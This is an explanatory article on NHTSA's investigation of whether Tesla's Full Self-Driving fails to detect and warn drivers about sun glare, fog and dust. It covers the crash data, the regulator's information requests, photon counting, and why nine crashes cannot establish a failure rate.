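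## Judging a deployed system: the US investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

US law lets manufacturers sell a driving system without prior approval, so NHTSA began examining Tesla's visibility warnings only after people had been hurt. On 17 October 2024 it opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) of Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 feature that relies entirely on cameras and drives under the driver's supervision. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that occurred after a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury.

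On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002). According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, this is usually the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. By then the case covered nine crashes, but still only one death and one injury. NHTSA lists Tesla as the source for two of the nine, and crash reports or the media for the other seven. It is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

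The first phase covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the second phase, gives 3,203,754 in the copy hosted by the news site Drive Tesla Canada. The list of vehicles now includes model years up to 2026 instead of 2024, which probably explains most of the increase.

### The alleged defect

In 2024, NHTSA described the problem broadly, as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. The 2026 documents focus more narrowly on Tesla's degradation detection system, the run-time monitor meant to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough. The alleged defect is that in reduced visibility this monitor fails "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately".

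Poor vision alone doesn't meet that description. Suppose two cars drive into the same fog and both lose sight of a lorry 40 metres ahead. The first car warned its driver ten seconds earlier, and the second gave no warning. Only the second has the alleged defect. Tesla could therefore remedy the defect with earlier warnings, without fitting new sensors.

The narrower wording suits a Level 2 feature, because drivers can make up for the system's limits only if they know about them. The UN rules for driver assistance allow for the possibility that a system may not recognise every condition. NHTSA is asking whether failing to recognise common conditions is a safety defect.

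NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), its first letter to Tesla in the case, suggests that the drivers in the first four crashes may not have known that they, as Level 2 drivers, were responsible for selecting the ODD. A driver who believes the car selects it will probably wait for a warning.

### Visibility that the vehicle cannot clear

NHTSA defines reduced visibility as "circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear" and that stop the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Examples include airborne particles and light sources. According to a footnote, wipers may clear general rain, headlights may clear darkness, and the camera may adjust its exposure to handle bright light.

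This definition depends on the vehicle as well as the weather. The same low sun can count as reduced visibility for one car but not for another with a better camera. Rain may or may not count, because wipers clear water from the glass but not from the air in front of it. Electrek reports that condensation can form inside Tesla's camera housings, where wipers can't reach. This seems to fit the definition, although all of NHTSA's examples come from outside the car.

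Under the definition, no one has to set a visibility threshold in metres before knowing where the system fails. But a maker could argue that visibility wasn't reduced because the system should have coped. Investigators also need measurements that don't depend on the system, and NHTSA asked for some in a later letter, such as visibility range and fog density.

### What NHTSA found

In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the monitor didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. The public documents don't include the number of crashes in each group or how many seconds of warning any driver had. NHTSA says the data "raise concerns" but has not yet determined that a defect exists.

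Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, where the system again failed to detect the poor visibility or warned too late for the driver to react. In each of these crashes, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. This difference matters when designing a monitor, which can check for lost tracks but has no track to check if the vehicle was never detected.

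Tesla introduced the monitor in mid-2021, when it began phasing out radar and relying on cameras alone. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024. Tesla began developing an update to the monitor the next day. The dates suggest that the crash prompted the work, and NHTSA refers to updates Tesla made in response to known crashes.

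Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. "Affected" is a weak claim, since an alert that comes one second earlier may not change the outcome. Electrek concludes that the update wouldn't have helped in the other six, which goes a little further than NHTSA's summary. Even if the nine were a random sample of such crashes, three out of nine would be compatible with a true share from about 7% to 70%.

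The file may also be incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labels kept it from identifying FSD crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting in parts of the period. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), part of a separate audit, notes that Tesla submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. NHTSA (2025) says the audit will check whether any reports are still missing and whether those submitted contain all the required data.

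If engineers search their logs for visibility alerts, they will miss crashes in which the monitor failed to raise one. NHTSA's 2024 letter covered crashes where the vehicle had detected reduced visibility or a consumer had alleged it. The 2026 letter adds crashes where a later assessment identified reduced visibility, which should help to find those without alerts. But it also requires FSD to have been engaged within the 15 seconds before the crash, down from 30, so it excludes a crash in which FSD switched off 20 seconds earlier.

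### The questions an assessor should ask

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter with 24 numbered requests, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The letter is a useful model for judging such a system because most of its technical questions have answers in seconds, metres or counts. The table lists the most relevant questions.

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| How long after an obscurity comes into view does the system recognise it? | The car drives with impaired vision in the meantime |
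| How long after recognition does it decide to stay engaged or disengage? | A slow decision uses up the driver's time |
| How long after detection does it alert the driver? | Detection alone doesn't help a supervising driver |
| How long after the alert does it disengage? | This is the time the driver has to take over |
| Does it brake, slow down or steer at or before disengagement? | Slowing down gives the driver more time |
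| Which conditions can it not recognise? | The driver gets no warning in these |
| At what distance can it detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare? | The car has to be able to stop within that distance |
| How accurately does it measure relative speed in the same conditions? | A wrong closing speed delays braking |
| How many correct alarms, false alarms and misses did the monitor have in testing, and at what threshold? | A maker can lower one kind of error by raising the other |
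| In each crash, how long before impact did the last visibility alert come? | This shows whether the driver could have acted |

The time a system takes to recognise poor visibility has to be added to the time between its alert and its disengagement. Suppose two cars enter a dust cloud at 25 metres per second, and both alert the driver as soon as they recognise the dust and disengage five seconds later. If one recognises the dust after one second and the other after six, the second car travels 125 metres further before alerting its driver. If a maker published only the time from alert to disengagement, the figure would be the same for both cars.

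An average recognition time also leaves out conditions the system never recognised, because they have no recognition time. NHTSA partly covered this gap by asking for misses and for conditions the system cannot recognise. It should also have asked for the distance at which the system reliably detects a given object. In its letter, NHTSA asked for the maximum detection distance without naming an object or an acceptable miss rate, so Tesla could answer with the furthest distance at which the system ever detected a lorry.

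Several of NHTSA's requests concern the alert itself. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks why, and requests any studies of how this affected safety. A driver who isn't looking at the screen can easily miss a silent alert, though frequent false alarms might have been a good reason for the change. NHTSA also asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking, and whether those changes caused more missed detections.

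The remaining questions about the driver are harder to answer with a measurement. NHTSA wants to know where drivers may keep their hands, what they may do while FSD is on, and how this affects their reaction times. It also quotes 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. If drivers are supposed to choose the ODD, such statements are part of the guidance they have for choosing it. Tesla says in one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Musk says in another that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video that says FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

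### Tesla's case for cameras

Tesla's formal position is that the driver remains in charge. NHTSA's letter cites a footnote on Tesla's website that says FSD requires active supervision and doesn't make the vehicle autonomous. This is correct for a Level 2 feature, but it doesn't answer the allegation that the system failed to tell drivers when they were needed.

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Musk's argument that radar made perception worse by reducing the signal-to-noise ratio once vision had become good enough. The argument has some basis, because a fusion network can perform worse with a bad sensor than without it. But it concerns average performance with ordinary radar, and in glare, fog and dust the bad sensor is the camera.

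Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which Musk told the site's editor that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone. He also said no such radar existed, which the editor disputes. "Radar Saves Us" is an internal Tesla document that NHTSA considers relevant to the company's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek infers from the document's title that it almost certainly shows radar detecting things that cameras miss, but this is a guess because the contents aren't public.

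### Can photon counting eliminate glare?

Tesla's most specific technical claim is that it has developed a "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates the degradation glare causes. According to NHTSA, Tesla said this in public statements, including an earnings call in April 2025. In July 2026, NHTSA was still asking for a technical description of the capability and a list of the cars that have it.

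The name suggests that the network receives raw sensor readings instead of finished images. A camera normally processes its readings to make the picture look good to people, for example by brightening shadows and cutting off highlights. This can discard differences that the sensor recorded, so a network that uses the raw readings may detect objects that are missing from the finished image.

How much this helps depends on where the difference was lost. The table uses the camera from the earlier examples, whose pixels hold 10,000 electrons, and assumes its raw readings run from 0 to 4,095.

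| Situation | Electrons from pedestrian and background | Finished image | Raw readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing turns everything above 8,000 electrons white | 8,200 and 8,400 | 255 and 255 | 3,358 and 3,440 |
| Stray light, with no cut-off | 8,200 and 8,400 | 209 and 214 | 3,358 and 3,440 |
| Both pixels are full | 10,000 and 10,000 | 255 and 255 | 4,095 and 4,095 |

In the first case, the raw readings restore a difference that processing had removed. In the second, the raw readings have finer steps, but the stray light adds as much noise as in the earlier glare example, so the pedestrian is no easier to tell from the background. In the third, the sensor never recorded a difference.

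If Tesla means the name literally, the sensor would still have a limit, though a different one, because even a sensor that counts single photons has a maximum count per exposure. Shorter exposures would extend the range, but with the drawbacks described earlier for noise and flickering lights. The change therefore plausibly reduces the effect of glare, but unprocessed readings can't eliminate glare or restore light that fog or dust has blocked.

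The alleged defect concerns the warning, so better vision wouldn't settle the case. It could even lead to fewer warnings if Tesla concluded that the cameras now cope with glare and made the monitor less sensitive. Drivers would then get less notice when glare still impaired the cameras. NHTSA asks whether Tesla adjusted the monitor's thresholds because of photon counting. It also asks Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether photon counting would have improved detection.

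### What nine crashes cannot show

The nine crashes can show that a failure occurs, but not how often. Each is in the file because a car with FSD engaged crashed in poor visibility. When the monitor warns in time and the driver takes over, there is usually no crash to report. Suppose FSD cars met dense fog 10,000 times and the monitor failed ten times, with nine of those failures ending in a crash. The file would contain the same number of crashes if the monitor had failed 5,000 times and attentive drivers had prevented all but nine crashes.

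Dividing nine by 3.2 million vehicles doesn't give a useful rate, because some of these cars rarely or never use FSD. *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they’ve waited for* (2026), from the Tesla news site Teslarati, reports 1.74 million paying FSD customers in the third quarter of 2026, including customers outside the United States. A meaningful rate would need the number of miles driven with FSD in glare, fog and dust. NHTSA asks Tesla for mileage by month, model and driving mode, but not by visibility, so even a complete answer wouldn't provide that number.

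Nine crashes are also too few to compare glare with fog, or one software version with another. NHTSA's earlier analysis of Autopilot, Tesla's older assistance feature, covered 956 crashes, which was enough to sort them by type. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counts 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. That total covers all conditions and isn't limited to FSD, so we can't tell from it how many cases like the nine exist.

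Tesla's own safety figures cover many miles but don't separate them by visibility. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives about 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, compared with about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features. Tesla estimates the US average at about 699,000. Musk's claim that FSD is seven times safer is based on the US average. The comparison with manually driven Teslas is fairer and gives a factor of about 2.5.

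A good average can hide poor performance in glare. Suppose drivers use FSD for 600 million miles, 1% of them in poor visibility. If it has one major collision per 6 million miles in clear conditions and one per 500,000 in poor visibility, the total is

594 / 6 + 6 / 0.5 = 99 + 12 = 111 collisions

or one per 5.4 million miles, which is within Tesla's published range. If people driving without FSD had one collision per million miles in the same poor visibility, FSD would be twice as dangerous there and still look much safer overall. These collision rates are invented, and the real ones could favour FSD in fog as well. Neither the nine crashes nor Tesla's averages can settle that.

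### Where the case stands

Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026, with penalties of up to $27,874 a day for failing to respond. Tesla may have replied later, because NHTSA can grant extensions. In a parallel investigation of traffic violations by FSD, NHTSA (2026) moved the deadline for one answer from 19 January to 23 February. Digital Trends (2026) still described the visibility investigation as open in October, and no published answer, recall or closure was known by early December. Electrek says NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would be by September 2027.

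Meanwhile, Tesla continues to change the software, and in November 2026 it began releasing version 15 of FSD to early users. According to release notes reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), this version will handle speed better in bad weather. The crashes involved earlier versions, so NHTSA will have to establish which of its findings still apply. According to the same notes, the camera watching the driver will work more often when the driver wears a hat or sunglasses. But monitoring will be less strict in the settings for faster driving, where the car covers more road before a driver who has looked away can respond to a late warning.
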